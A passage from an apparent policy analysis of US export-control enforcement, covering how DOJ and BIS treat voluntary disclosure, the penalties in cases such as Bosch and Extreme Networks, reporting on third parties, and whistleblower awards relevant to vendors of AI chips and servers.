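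NSD had defended its stricter terms in the 2024 policy by arguing that violations of export controls and sanctions "harm our national security or have the potential to cause such harm". The argument is especially strong for chips. When a company pays bribes to win a contract, giving up the profit removes most of what it gained, and the company can sometimes compensate the victims, but no payment can bring back servers sold to a Chinese military laboratory. A company that expects to lose only its profits might also take less care.

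On the other hand, an early report is more likely to limit the damage when a buyer is diverting servers than when a company has already paid bribes. A strict policy that produced few disclosures would not have protected national security very well. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, count only four public resolutions under NSD's policy in a decade, though that doesn't show how many more companies would have come forward under better terms.

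Two of the four cases ended in declinations, one for the biochemical company MilliporeSigma and one for the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit. Fagell and colleagues regard both mainly as victims of fraud by their own employees. The software company SAP and the chemical company Unicat had made more ordinary commercial sales to countries under US sanctions, and both received non-prosecution agreements. Fagell and colleagues therefore doubt that NSD would readily give declinations to businesses that had profited from export crimes. NSD could still class almost all such crimes as serious, because "nature and seriousness" is one of the aggravating circumstances and the department has not explained how prosecutors should assess it.

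The new policy also removed the little guidance NSD had given. The old list of national security factors no longer has official status, so vendors know less than before about which exports NSD considers especially serious. Prosecutors can still weigh the objection that export crimes deserve less leniency, but they now do so case by case. NSD's first declination under the policy, for Bosch in June 2026, offers some reassurance because it concerned ordinary commercial sales to a company on the Entity List. Best, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues Its First Corporate Declination*, call it a first look at how NSD will apply the policy. But Bosch was selling sensors, so the case is weak evidence of how NSD would treat a vendor of AI chips.

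### Disclosing only to Commerce

Law firms disagree on whether a disclosure to BIS alone earns a company credit from prosecutors. *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says it will not, while Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) says some disclosures to other agencies may count.

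Under a footnote to the policy, which Andrews and colleagues quote, disclosures made only to federal regulators such as BIS generally do not qualify for voluntary disclosure credit. A good-faith disclosure to a regulator "may qualify if appropriate under the circumstances", but the department does not describe those circumstances. Even if the disclosure does not qualify, prosecutors may consider it as part of the company's cooperation and remediation.

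The company could also lose the near-miss terms in Part II, which Paul Weiss describes as covering good-faith reports to the Justice Department. The flow chart in the May 2025 policy includes a question about whether the company reported "to DOJ". On this reading, a vendor that told only BIS would fall under Part III, with at most 50 per cent off the fine and no promise of a non-prosecution agreement.

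The problem is worst when a company doesn't yet know it has a crime to report. Suppose a server maker notifies OEE on 9 December 2026 that it shipped servers to Singapore by mistake. In February its lawyers find a message in which a salesperson told the buyer to leave its Chinese parent off the forms. The mistake now looks like a crime, and the server maker should tell NSD at once instead of saving the message for the narrative it owes OEE in June. If OEE has already passed the case to prosecutors, they may say they already knew of the misconduct. The server maker would have a good argument that it reported to OEE in good faith and went to NSD as soon as it had evidence of intent, but prosecutors would decide whether to accept it.

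When a company already has evidence of intent, it is safest to notify the Commerce and Justice Departments on the same day. Notifying OEE does not protect the company from prosecution, and the internal messages in the full narrative may lead OEE to refer the case. A company that sends those messages only to OEE may give prosecutors evidence for their case without getting a declination.

An honest mistake is not a crime, so a company that reported one to prosecutors as well would add legal costs for no benefit.

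### Where to file

On 30 March 2026, the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) asked companies to disclose directly to it potential crimes under US national security laws generally, including those on sanctions and export controls, according to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ National Security Division Issues Guidance on Voluntary Self-Disclosures*. Companies file by email with the company's name in the subject line, according to Akin's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process*. Akin also advises companies to update their internal procedures so that someone promptly checks possible export violations for criminal exposure.

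A company that discloses in good faith to the wrong office within the Justice Department shouldn't lose credit, because the disclosure still qualifies if another part of the department takes over the investigation. A vendor might have reason to go to a local US attorney, for example because that office is already prosecuting one of its customers. Fagell and colleagues point out that the department has left the role of US attorneys in these cases unclear. The policy requires approval from the head of the relevant division "and/or" the US attorney, which doesn't settle who decides if the two disagree. A vendor disclosing an export crime has little to gain from testing this ambiguity and can write to NSD, with a copy to the US attorney.

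### Violations found in an acquired company

The department has a separate policy for misconduct, including export crimes, that a company uncovers while checking a business it is buying or has bought. The May 2025 text cross-references this acquisitions policy. The March 2026 policy replaced the policies of individual divisions and US attorneys, but the acquisitions policy already applied to the whole department. Under the version announced in October 2023, a buyer that discloses within six months of closing the deal, cooperates, and remediates within a year can expect a declination. Prosecutors can extend both periods where that is reasonable.

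The protection is for the buyer, and under NSD's 2024 policy the acquired business could not expect a declination on the same terms. For example, the private equity firm White Deer disclosed that Unicat, which it had recently bought, had sold chemical catalysts to customers in Iran, Venezuela and Cuba. In a 2025 settlement, NSD declined to prosecute White Deer but required a non-prosecution agreement from Unicat. Under the new policy, an acquired business can earn its own declination if it meets the conditions of Part I.

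Suppose a server maker buys a Malaysian distributor on 15 January 2027 and finds in April that the distributor's staff had been sending servers to China. The server maker would have until 15 July to disclose to NSD. It should notify OEE separately, because the Justice Department's deadline does not affect Commerce's rules. It also has to stop the shipments as soon as it finds out. Any that continue under its ownership would not count as inherited, so its protection for the distributor's past conduct would not cover them.

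## What companies have paid with and without disclosure

BIS publishes the orders that settle its civil cases, and the Justice Department publishes its agreements with companies, so anyone can check some of the benefits companies have received for disclosing violations. The table compares seven civil penalties with the value of the exports that led to them.

| Company | Disclosed? | What it exported without a licence | Value | Civil penalty | Penalty as share of value |
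|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Yes | Semiconductor wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Integra Technologies | Yes | Transistors and related products to Russia | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Exyte | Yes | Equipment for a chip factory in Beijing | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |
| Bosch | Yes | Sensors and software to Huawei | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |
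| Seagate | No | Disk drives to Huawei | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence | No | Chip design tools to a Chinese military university | About $45 million | $95 million | About 210% |
| Applied Materials | No | Chipmaking machines to a company on the Entity List | About $126 million | $252 million | 200% |

The Bosch figures are from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), and those for the other three companies that disclosed are from the law firm Troutman. BIS valued Seagate's drives at about $1.1 billion when it announced the settlement in April 2023. Cadence's guilty plea covered about $45 million in sales. Miller & Chevalier reports that Applied Materials paid twice the value of its transactions, so they were worth about $126 million.

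Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, also disclosed its violations before agreeing to pay $1 million in February 2026.

Two of the most serious cases involved companies that did not self-disclose. Cadence's customer, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this. After Cadence's lawyers spotted the connection and moved to drop the customer, the company kept exporting to another business associated with that customer. BIS charged those later exports under General Prohibition Ten, the ban on dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation. Applied Materials moved assembly to South Korea to keep a customer that BIS had just added to the Entity List.

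### Bosch's four years of sales to Huawei

Bosch, a German engineering group, is the best-documented case of a company that disclosed. Its subsidiary Bosch Sensortec sold Huawei motion and pressure sensors for phones, wearable devices and cars. Another subsidiary, ETAS, sold Huawei security software for car electronics. BIS classes all these products as EAR99, its category for less sensitive goods that usually need no licence.

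The products were also made outside the United States, so US export rules would not normally have applied to them. But in August 2020 BIS extended its controls on Huawei to foreign goods made with certain equipment derived from US technology. Bosch used such equipment to make or test the products. Between 16 September 2020 and 26 September 2024, Bosch made 103 unlicensed sales of sensors, worth $70.4 million, and six of software, worth $1.9 million.

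The trouble began with an email. On 25 August 2020 a compliance employee in Germany told managers at Bosch Sensortec that the new rule did not affect them because their sensors contained little American content. The employee had confused two rules. One depends on how much American content a product contains, and the Huawei rule depends on the tools used to make it. Bosch's export control team in the United States consisted mainly of two people, one of them part-time on the subject, and nobody corrected the mistake. A Bosch Sensortec executive relied on the email for years despite a series of warnings:

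- **September 2020.** A company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch Sensortec wrote that it should assume the rule applied. Bosch sent back an inaccurate assurance. The company explained the problem again, and nobody at Bosch followed it up.
- **September 2020.** A Bosch compliance specialist in the United States sent detailed questions about production equipment. The executive replied that the team had no time to spare during the chip shortage. BIS thinks full answers would probably have exposed the error.
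- **February 2021.** A compliance employee in Germany correctly told a Bosch factory that sensors made on a supplier's machines must not go to Huawei. The executive sent the factory the old email, and staff there signed the supplier's certificate anyway.
- **May 2023.** An employee forwarded newer internal guidance that contradicted the email. The head of Bosch Sensortec told the executive to "make sure that answers here are controlled by you". BIS found no evidence of any follow-up.
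- **June 2023.** A prospective supplier refused to let its chips go to Huawei and cited the $300 million Seagate penalty. A Bosch compliance employee wrongly put this down to the supplier's internal policy, and the head of Bosch Sensortec concluded that the supplier was unsuitable.

Bosch had set up an automatic block on Huawei orders, but its compliance staff in Germany kept releasing the orders, relying on the 2020 email.

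The penalty of $36,184,680 is exactly half the value of the sales. Half is the maximum in BIS's penalty matrix for a company that disclosed a non-egregious violation, so the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) evidently treated Bosch's violation as non-egregious despite the warnings. OEE imposed that maximum even though Bosch had cooperated and hired 66 more compliance staff. Either OEE gave Bosch no credit for these steps beyond the halving, or the ignored warnings offset the credit.

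The September 2024 changes to the guidelines cost Bosch at least $22 million, although nearly all its sales took place while the old guidelines were in force. The old cap of $125,000 per violation would have limited its penalty for 109 violations to $13.6 million.

### How one payment settled two debts

The Justice Department also required Bosch to give up its profits, which it calculated at $11,430,098 before tax. Each department credited Bosch for money it paid to the other. The Department of Justice (2026) described its part of this arrangement in a letter to Bosch's lawyers, and BIS described its part in its order.

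| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Profits that Bosch owes under its agreement with the Justice Department | $11,430,098 |
| Part that the Justice Department treats as paid through the civil penalty | $7,829,069 |
| What Bosch still has to pay under that agreement | $3,601,029 |
| Civil penalty | $36,184,680 |
| Part that BIS suspends until Bosch has paid the Justice Department, then counts as paid | $3,601,029 |
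| What Bosch pays to the Commerce Department | $32,583,651 |
| Total cash from Bosch | $36,184,680 |

The $3.6 million payment therefore counts towards both debts. Some summaries add it to the civil penalty, including Mondaq's *Bosch Agrees to Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS*, which puts Bosch's total at roughly $39.8 million. Bosch would have owed that much only if BIS had not credited the payment. Without any credits, the total would have been $47.6 million.

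Giving up the profits therefore cost Bosch nothing beyond the civil penalty, so calling it an extra payment is misleading. The same would be true whenever the civil penalty exceeds the profit and the two departments credit payments in this way. If Bosch failed to pay the Justice Department, the suspended part of the civil penalty would become due immediately, and a company that doesn't pay a BIS penalty can lose its export privileges for a year.

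### Why prosecutors let Bosch go

Bosch told both departments about the sales while still investigating them. In its letter, the Justice Department said it declined to prosecute because of Bosch's timely disclosure, its cooperation, its improvements to compliance, and the adequacy of the civil penalty. In the department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the division's head, John Eisenberg, said the outcome reflected "clear benefits" for companies that report promptly.

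It is hard to tell how much Bosch benefited from the declination, because nobody established that it had acted wilfully, as a crime requires. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, presents the absence of wilfulness as a fact, but the declination letter gives it only as Bosch's belief, which the department neither accepts nor rejects. If Bosch was right, prosecutors gave up a case they could not have won, but the declination was a large benefit to the company if a jury might have seen the executive's conduct as deliberate avoidance of the truth. The letter leaves prosecutors free to charge individuals, and to reopen the case against Bosch if they learn something that changes their assessment.

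The department also found no aggravating circumstances, although the sales lasted four years and went to a company at the centre of US controls on China. This gives some indication of what NSD considers aggravating. The reason may be that the products were consumer-grade or that there was no clear intent.

NSD's two earlier declinations, for MilliporeSigma and the Universities Space Research Association, were more lenient than the non-prosecution agreement presumed under the old policy. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bosch Case Provides First Glimpse* contrasts that presumption with the current terms. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Prompt Cooperation Spares Company from Prosecution* (2026) describes the MilliporeSigma case as one of illegal exports to China.

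### Extreme Networks, a few days too late

Extreme Networks, a network equipment maker based in North Carolina, was the first company to get the "near miss" terms in Part II of the Justice Department's policy. In March 2018 its Russian subsidiary bought customer contracts, one of which named the Moscow Machinery Building Plant Avangard as the end user. Avangard makes missiles for Russia's S-300 and S-400 air defence systems. The United States had sanctioned Avangard's parent company in 2014, and those sanctions also applied to Avangard.

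Staff at the subsidiary kept selling to Avangard until March 2022 and hid the sales from the company's compliance department by naming a different Russian business on the orders. They told Avangard's staff to give the same false name when registering on Extreme's customer website. According to the sanctions enforcement blog Mr. Sanctions (*October 27, 2026*, 2026), seven of nine orders still carried Avangard's email addresses or its Moscow office address. Compliance staff twice asked a distributor for the end user's website, and both times it sent Avangard's. The distributor then said this was a mistake, and Extreme approved the orders.

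Morrison Foerster give the sequence that led to the disclosure:

1. In April 2022 a whistleblower reported some of the misconduct, and Extreme investigated with the help of outside lawyers.
2. Several months later it received more allegations and reopened the investigation.
3. In October 2022, with that investigation still under way, an investigative journalist contacted the company with information suggesting that the Russian staff had acted wilfully.
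4. Extreme disclosed the matter to NSD a few days before the article appeared.

The Justice Department decided that Extreme had come forward in anticipation of the article, so the policy's rule on imminent exposure made the company ineligible for a declination. Prosecutors reward disclosure because it gives them information they would otherwise lack, and the press could have given them much of the same information within days. The rule makes sense as an incentive, because companies would have little reason to report early if they could wait until a reporter called.

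The rule is harsher on a company that first learns of a crime from a reporter, because it has no earlier chance to disclose. Extreme, by contrast, had already received two rounds of allegations and could have sent NSD a short notice after either, much as Bosch disclosed in the middle of its investigation. But the early allegations were incomplete, and the first evidence of intent seems to have come from the journalist. The department gave significant weight to Extreme's earlier good-faith attempts to investigate.

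Extreme also handed over nearly 400,000 documents, made employees available for interviews, closed the Russian subsidiary and dropped the distributor. In return it got a non-prosecution agreement without a monitor. It lasts three years, although the policy says near-miss agreements should last less than three. The agreement does not protect individuals.

The Treasury Department, which enforces sanctions, announced its own settlement on the same day, 27 October 2026. It counted the same disclosure as voluntary but classed the case as egregious. Its guidelines set the base penalty for such cases at half the statutory maximum, which came to $1,699,650. Treasury reduced this by 10 per cent, to $1,529,685.

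Here too, summaries have counted money twice. Appel (2026), in *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ “near-miss” non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations*, puts the penalties at more than $2.5 million, which is the sum of the headline amounts. But Treasury treats $487,861 of its penalty as paid through the criminal fine, so Extreme pays about half a million dollars less:

| Payment | Amount |
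|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $487,861 |
| Forfeiture | $487,861 |
| Treasury penalty, after the credit for the criminal fine | $1,041,824 |
| Total | $2,017,546 |

That is more than four times the revenue from the sales, which was under $500,000.

Missing the deadline may have added little to what Extreme paid. If NSD had accepted the disclosure and declined to prosecute, Extreme would have paid no fine, but Treasury would then have had no fine to credit and could have collected its whole $1,529,685. If Extreme had also had to give up as much as it forfeited, its total would still have been $2,017,546 without a credit from Treasury, or $487,861 less with full credit for that payment. The more lasting consequences of being late are three years of reporting and compliance obligations, and an agreement that prosecutors can hold against the company in a future case.

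### A clue to how prosecutors set the fine

The US Sentencing Guidelines have no fine range for export crimes, so prosecutors need another starting point for the reductions in Part II. Extreme's case offers some evidence that they may use twice the proceeds of the sales. Its fine equals its forfeiture to the cent, as it would if prosecutors had doubled the proceeds and then taken off 50 per cent, the smallest reduction that Part II allows.

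Cadence's plea fits the same method. Its criminal fine of about $72.5 million was 80 per cent of twice its $45.3 million in illegal sales, which looks like a 20 per cent reduction for cooperating without self-disclosing. The departments also credited penalties against each other, so Cadence's combined bill of $140 million was roughly the BIS penalty plus the forfeiture, and the criminal fine added almost nothing.

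Two cases are weak evidence that NSD starts from twice the sales, and the reasoning behind Extreme's fine may have been different. If NSD does start there, a chip vendor's fine would be much larger than under the ordinary method for companies. A near miss on $50 million of illegal server sales would bring a fine of $25 million to $50 million, compared with $1.5 million to $3 million under the ordinary method if the profit were $10 million.

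### What the comparison can show

Bosch, Exyte and Integra, which disclosed their violations, each paid a civil penalty of about half the value of their exports, whereas Cadence and Applied Materials, which did not, paid about twice the value. This gap is not a reliable measure of the effect of disclosure, because the cases also differ in how sensitive the goods were, who bought them and what managers knew, all of which affect the penalty.

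Applied Materials and Bosch are useful to compare because BIS traced both cases to compliance staff who applied the wrong legal test. Applied Materials paid four times as large a share as Bosch, which fits the matrix, where nondisclosure and an egregious finding each double the ceiling for transactions of this size. If Applied Materials had disclosed and OEE had still classed the case as egregious, the ceiling on its base penalty would have been about $126 million instead of $252 million. Outsiders can't tell whether disclosure would also have persuaded OEE to class the case as non-egregious. Selling chipmaking machines to a newly listed customer was more serious than selling phone sensors.

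Seagate sold to the same buyer as Bosch and broke the same August 2020 rule, but did not disclose. It paid 27 per cent of the value of its sales, about half of Bosch's share. One possible reason is that BIS settled with Seagate under the older guidelines. Another is that a penalty at Bosch's rate would have been about $550 million, which BIS may have thought it could not get in a negotiated settlement. Taken alone, the two orders do not suggest that BIS treats companies better when they disclose.

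Penalties also varied widely among the four companies that disclosed. GlobalFoundries, a contract chip manufacturer, made 74 unlicensed shipments. For a disclosed, non-egregious case, the matrix allowed a penalty of half the shipments' value, or about $8.6 million, and GlobalFoundries paid around 6 per cent of that. Bosch paid 100 per cent of what the matrix allowed in its case. BIS settled with GlobalFoundries in late 2024 under the previous administration and with Bosch in June 2026 under the present one, so the change in who ran enforcement may explain part of the difference.

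The table omits companies that violated the rules, kept quiet and were never caught, and companies that disclosed and received a no-action or warning letter. Neither group paid anything. Omitting the first group makes silence look more expensive than it is on average, and omitting the second does the same for disclosure. Nobody knows the size of the first group, and BIS publishes very little about the second. The table therefore shows what companies pay once BIS has decided to fine them, but not the average result of either choice.

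In these published BIS orders, disclosure has not guaranteed a small penalty, but no company that disclosed has paid close to twice the value of its exports. Both companies that paid that much had not disclosed their violations.

### Fined despite coming forward

Exyte's penalty drew the strongest complaint. Its Chinese subsidiary arranged 13 deliveries of factory equipment, such as flowmeters and pressure transmitters, to a Beijing plant of SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer on the Entity List. Some of the equipment came through local suppliers and distributors, and all of it was EAR99. The subsidiary knew where the goods were going but did not realise that a delivery between two Chinese companies could need an American licence. Exyte investigated, disclosed the deliveries and hired outside lawyers, but BIS still fined it $1.5 million on sales of $2.8 million.

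Troutman sees this as in tension with what BIS had told companies. Officials had repeatedly stressed that nearly all disclosures ended in a letter and that companies that came forward were very rarely fined. The firm adds that BIS had lost nearly all its most experienced senior staff within a year. New officials need not feel bound by the earlier reassurances, which went well beyond the written rules.

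BIS has never said that everyone who discloses will escape a fine. Under its 2024 rule, it prefers to settle without payment only for low-value violations with few aggravating factors. On this view, Exyte did not qualify, because its goods went to a listed Chinese chip plant and BIS blamed inadequate compliance controls. Troutman accepts that BIS's fines for disclosers have been concentrated in cases involving Russia, the Entity List or semiconductors. In BIS's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), David Peters, the head of export enforcement, answered the broader complaint by presenting a large fine as a benefit of disclosure, since it could have been larger.

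That answer is sound for a company that BIS would have caught, but much weaker for Exyte. Without disclosure, the penalty ceiling for a non-egregious case would have been about $2.8 million, so disclosing saved Exyte perhaps $1.3 million if OEE would have found the deliveries on its own. OEE might well never have heard of them, because they were 13 small transactions inside China, some of them through local distributors. Chip vendors also have particular reason to worry about the complaint, because almost any diversion of AI chips to China will be among the sensitive cases in which BIS does fine disclosers.

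In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, his February 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, Peters (2026) listed Exyte alongside Cadence and Applied Materials as evidence of tougher enforcement, without mentioning that Exyte had disclosed. He told companies to follow the law "or be prepared for the consequences".

### Penalty totals from 2024 to 2026

Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that total monetary penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that BIS had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties in 2026 as in 2025. He contrasted this with "anemic" penalties before the Trump administration.

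The choice of starting year makes the comparison look more favorable. BIS fined Seagate $300 million in April 2023, under the previous administration. That penalty remains the largest BIS has imposed in a case without a parallel criminal resolution, and it nearly equals the total for 2025.

The 2025 and 2026 figures also seem to measure different things. The two large civil settlements of 2026 that Kessler named, with Applied Materials and Bosch, total $288 million. If they make up nearly all of the 2026 administrative penalties, and that year's penalties are double the 2025 amount, then administrative penalties in 2025 were around $144 million. The other $180 million or so of the 2025 total would have to be criminal fines or other payments that courts imposed with BIS's help.

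A few cases dominate every total. Cadence's combined $140 million is more than 40 per cent of the 2025 figure, and Applied Materials accounts for most of the known civil penalties in 2026. The rise shows that BIS has become willing to demand very large sums from a few companies, but not that it catches more violations, which is what a company deciding whether to disclose would most want to know.

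## Reporting another company's violation

A chip vendor whose distributor smuggled servers into China may have broken no rule itself. It then has no violation of its own to disclose and no penalty to reduce, but it can still report the distributor's violation to the government, which is called a third-party report. BIS encourages these reports but gives companies little in return. The government offers cash rewards only to individuals, who may include the vendor's own employees.

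### Credit towards a future penalty

Anyone can report a suspected violation to the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE), and BIS has a confidential reporting form. The reward for a company is a mitigating factor called exceptional cooperation, which matters only if OEE later penalises the company for its own violation.

In its penalty guidelines, BIS lists three questions about help against other people.

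| Question | Must the help have produced a case? |
|---|---|
| Did the company substantially assist an OEE investigation of someone else? | BIS does not require it. |
| Has the company previously made substantial voluntary efforts to give federal law enforcement information? | No. BIS mentions tips that led to enforcement only as an example. |
| Has the company previously disclosed other people's conduct, leading to enforcement action by OEE? | Yes. |

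BIS added the last question in September 2024 to encourage companies to disclose others' wrongdoing. It changes little, because a tip that led to a penalty already counted as a voluntary effort. A vendor whose tip did not lead to a penalty can still rely on the older, broader wording, and its argument will be stronger if its tip to OEE contained serial numbers and delivery records instead of a rumour.

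Axelrod had already publicised the credit in his memorandum of 18 April 2023. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Updates Policy to Incentivize Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Significant EAR Violations*, he wanted companies' compliance programmes to include a process for disclosing other companies' violations and their own. BIS's 2017 compliance guidelines had not linked compliance programmes to reporting other companies' violations. Axelrod promised that BIS would "aggressively investigate" tips. If a tip led to enforcement, OEE would count it in favour of the company that reported it in any later case against that company, even one about unrelated conduct.

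Neither the memorandum nor the 2024 rule specifies the size of the credit. Lew (2024), in *To Report Or Not To Report Others' Export Control Violations*, compares it to a rainy day fund, which is most useful to a company that exports a lot and will probably make a mistake eventually. OEE may refuse the credit if BIS already knew about the violation, even if the reporting company could not have known that. A later administration could also abolish the credit. Reporting takes staff time and perhaps legal fees. Agents may want to interview the company's employees, and may then start asking about its own exports.

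Lew suggests that a company might also report a competitor to even the playing field. That motive doesn't help much with diversion. A server maker may win customers by reporting a rival's illegal sales, but it will probably lose its own distributor's orders if it reports that distributor. OEE offers the same credit for both kinds of report. I expect this policy to attract more tips about rivals than about customers, although a vendor usually knows far more about its customers.

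According to Lew, Axelrod said in January 2024 that BIS had received "more disclosures about misconduct by others than ever before". The statement is hard to interpret without a number, and the new controls on Russia may again explain part of the rise.

### Silence about a customer

Staying silent is an aggravating factor only when the firm itself committed the violation. Suppose two server makers each discover in December 2026 that 200 of their servers are in Shenzhen. The first sold them without a licence to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, which moved them there. The second sold them lawfully to a Thai distributor, which smuggled them there. If both stay silent, the first risks a heavier penalty, but OEE cannot penalise the second because it has committed no violation. The second must stop servicing the machines and correct any statements it made in a licence application, but it does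 not have to report the smuggling.

BIS punishes silence partly because it can keep the government from limiting the damage. That reason applies equally whether a company fails to report its own violation or a customer's. It may matter more when a customer did the smuggling, because a distributor that has smuggled servers once is likely to do it again, while a vendor that made an honest mistake can correct it.

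OEE might be able to address the gap when it assesses a firm's compliance programme. It considers whether the firm deliberately failed to disclose a significant violation "uncovered by" the programme, and here BIS left out the words about who committed the violation. Read literally, this could cover a customer's diversion that the vendor's compliance staff discovered. BIS probably did not intend that, since it said it made this change for consistency with the new aggravating factor. Even if the sentence does cover a customer's violation, the vendor's failure to report it would count against the vendor only if OEE was already penalising it for something else.

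### The freight forwarder case

The best-known example of credit for helping against another company is a small case involving Cargosave, a freight forwarder in Jamaica, New York. In late 2016, Cargosave twice helped an Iran-based exporter ship servers and network switches from the United States to Iran. The goods were worth about $17,408. BIS charged Cargosave with causing, aiding and abetting two violations.

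The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed no fine in its February 2024 *Settlement Agreement* with Cargosave, though it could have sought up to $356,579 for each violation. BIS ordered a two-year denial of export privileges but suspended the order on condition that Cargosave commit no further violations and complete export compliance training within 12 months. According to the agreement, Cargosave's help led to two seizures of goods, and the company later assisted in a separate investigation of a third party. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forwarder Penalty for Export Violations Eased for Informing on Another Company* links the absence of a fine to the April 2023 policy.

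The connection is plausible but hard to prove. Cargosave also eventually disclosed its own conduct and cooperated in its own case, either of which could explain a lighter outcome. BIS had been willing to settle less serious cases without payment since 2022. The fine Cargosave avoided may also have been small, because under the current penalty matrix the base penalty in a non-egregious case could not exceed the $17,408 value of the goods.

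Cargosave also differed from an innocent vendor because it had broken the rules years earlier, so it had a penalty to reduce when it helped BIS. The agreement does not mention any enforcement action against the third party, so the credit seems to have been for assisting an investigation, not for a successful tip. For a vendor with a clean record, the case shows at most that OEE will consider such help if the vendor later faces a penalty.

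### Check the vendor's own files first

Before reporting a customer, a vendor should find out whether it broke the rules itself. Agents investigating the customer will read its correspondence with the vendor, which may include an email from one of the vendor's salespeople suggesting that the customer leave its parent company off a form.

The vendor's credit for self-disclosure depends partly on whether it reports the violation before the government learns of it from another source. Emails that agents obtain from the customer count as another source, though the vendor's own tip does not. If the vendor reports the customer in January and discovers the salesperson's email in April, agents may have already read it in March.

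A vendor with real doubts about its own sale is therefore better off sending OEE an initial notice of its own possible violation. The vendor will have to name the customer in the full narrative anyway. If its review finds that the sale was lawful, the government still has the information about the customer, and the vendor has lost little except the cost of a more thorough report.

### Awards for individuals

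Employees can gain much more from reporting than their employers can. The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which works against money laundering, runs the main programme. Congress expanded the programme's awards in January 2021 and extended them to sanctions violations in December 2022. FinCEN (2026) invited tips in a February bulletin, and in April it proposed detailed rules in *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026).

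The Justice Department's Criminal Division runs a separate pilot programme, which it launched in August 2024 and expanded in May 2025.

| | Treasury | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
| Main offences relevant to exporters | Sanctions violations | Corporate sanctions offences, and trade and customs fraud |
| Minimum size of case | More than $1 million in fines, penalties and similar payments | More than $1 million in forfeited proceeds |
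| Award | 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects | Up to 30 per cent of the first $100 million forfeited, and up to 5 per cent of the next $400 million |
| Guaranteed minimum | 10 per cent for those who qualify | None |

Under FinCEN's proposal, a whistleblower must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case. The information can be second-hand, so an employee who heard about a shipment from a colleague could qualify. So could an outsider whose analysis of public records reveals something not generally known, perhaps by matching customs data to the owners of a shell company. The whistleblower can stay anonymous and live abroad. In October 2026, FinCEN translated a bulletin seeking tips on Iranian finance into seven languages, including Mandarin (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Issues Seven Foreign-Language Translations of Iran Whistleblower Bulletin*, 2026). Translated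 bulletins on export controls could similarly reach a warehouse worker in Malaysia who has seen servers leave for China.

Companies can't claim these awards. FinCEN would limit them to individuals, including those who report violations as part of their job. A compliance officer who traces a distributor's illegal sales to Iran could therefore receive a share of the penalty, while the server maker that paid for the investigation could at most receive a reduction in a future penalty.

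The Treasury programme's main weakness for chips is that it does not cover the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), though it does cover the statute behind most US sanctions. FinCEN can add an award for a related case only if the Treasury or the Justice Department has first won a case under one of the covered laws. Baker McKenzie reports that Axelrod pointed to these related cases as a way to reward tips about export violations, since many cases involve both sanctions and export controls. That works for servers smuggled to Iran or Russia, but it will often fail for servers smuggled to an ordinary company in China, because the smuggling may violate only export controls.

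The fine and the Treasury penalty in the Extreme Networks case totalled about $1.53 million. If a qualifying tip led to a similar case now and FinCEN counted both, the award would be between about $153,000 and $459,000. The Justice Department's programme would pay nothing, because the forfeiture is below its threshold.

Whistleblower advocates think FinCEN's proposed terms are too strict. A tip would count as voluntary only if it came before an official inquiry to the whistleblower or, in some circumstances, to their employer, so an employee could lose an award because agents had already written to the company. The National Whistleblower Center's *FinCEN Second Supplemental Comment* (2026) also argues that information should still qualify if the whistleblower voluntarily disclosed it to someone else before giving it to the government.

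### How an internal report starts a deadline

The 120-day exception in the Corporate Enforcement Policy applies when an employee reports a crime to both the company and the Justice Department. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that the 120 days run from the internal report and are an outer limit, since the company must disclose as soon as reasonably practicable.

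FinCEN has proposed its own 120-day period, which would apply to some insiders rather than to companies. To qualify for an award, these insiders would have to wait 120 days after obtaining information before giving it to FinCEN. FinCEN wants to give companies with strong audit and compliance programmes time to assess a problem and disclose it themselves.

Suppose a warehouse manager at a server maker tells the compliance department on 11 January 2027 that a salesperson is helping a distributor hide an Iranian buyer.

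- **11 January.** The company's 120 days begin. The manager can send the same information to the Justice Department and FinCEN that day.
- **11 May.** This is the last day on which the company can use the exception if the manager went to the Justice Department first. It is also the first day on which a compliance officer subject to the waiting period, who learned of the matter on 11 January, could go to FinCEN and remain eligible.

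The company may not know whether the manager has contacted anyone, so it has to assume that the deadline applies. It also can't safely use all 120 days, because Commerce has no equivalent exception. If the manager's tip leads a federal agency to open an inquiry in February and OEE first receives notice from the company in March, OEE will probably give it no credit, although the Justice Department might still accept the company's disclosure as timely.

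The 120-day deadline applies to crimes by the company. If the manager reports only that the distributor diverted servers the company had sold lawfully, the company has no crime of its own to disclose, so the deadline does not apply. The manager can still tell the government, and may be the only person in the company with a financial reason to do so.

### Reporting duties that already exist

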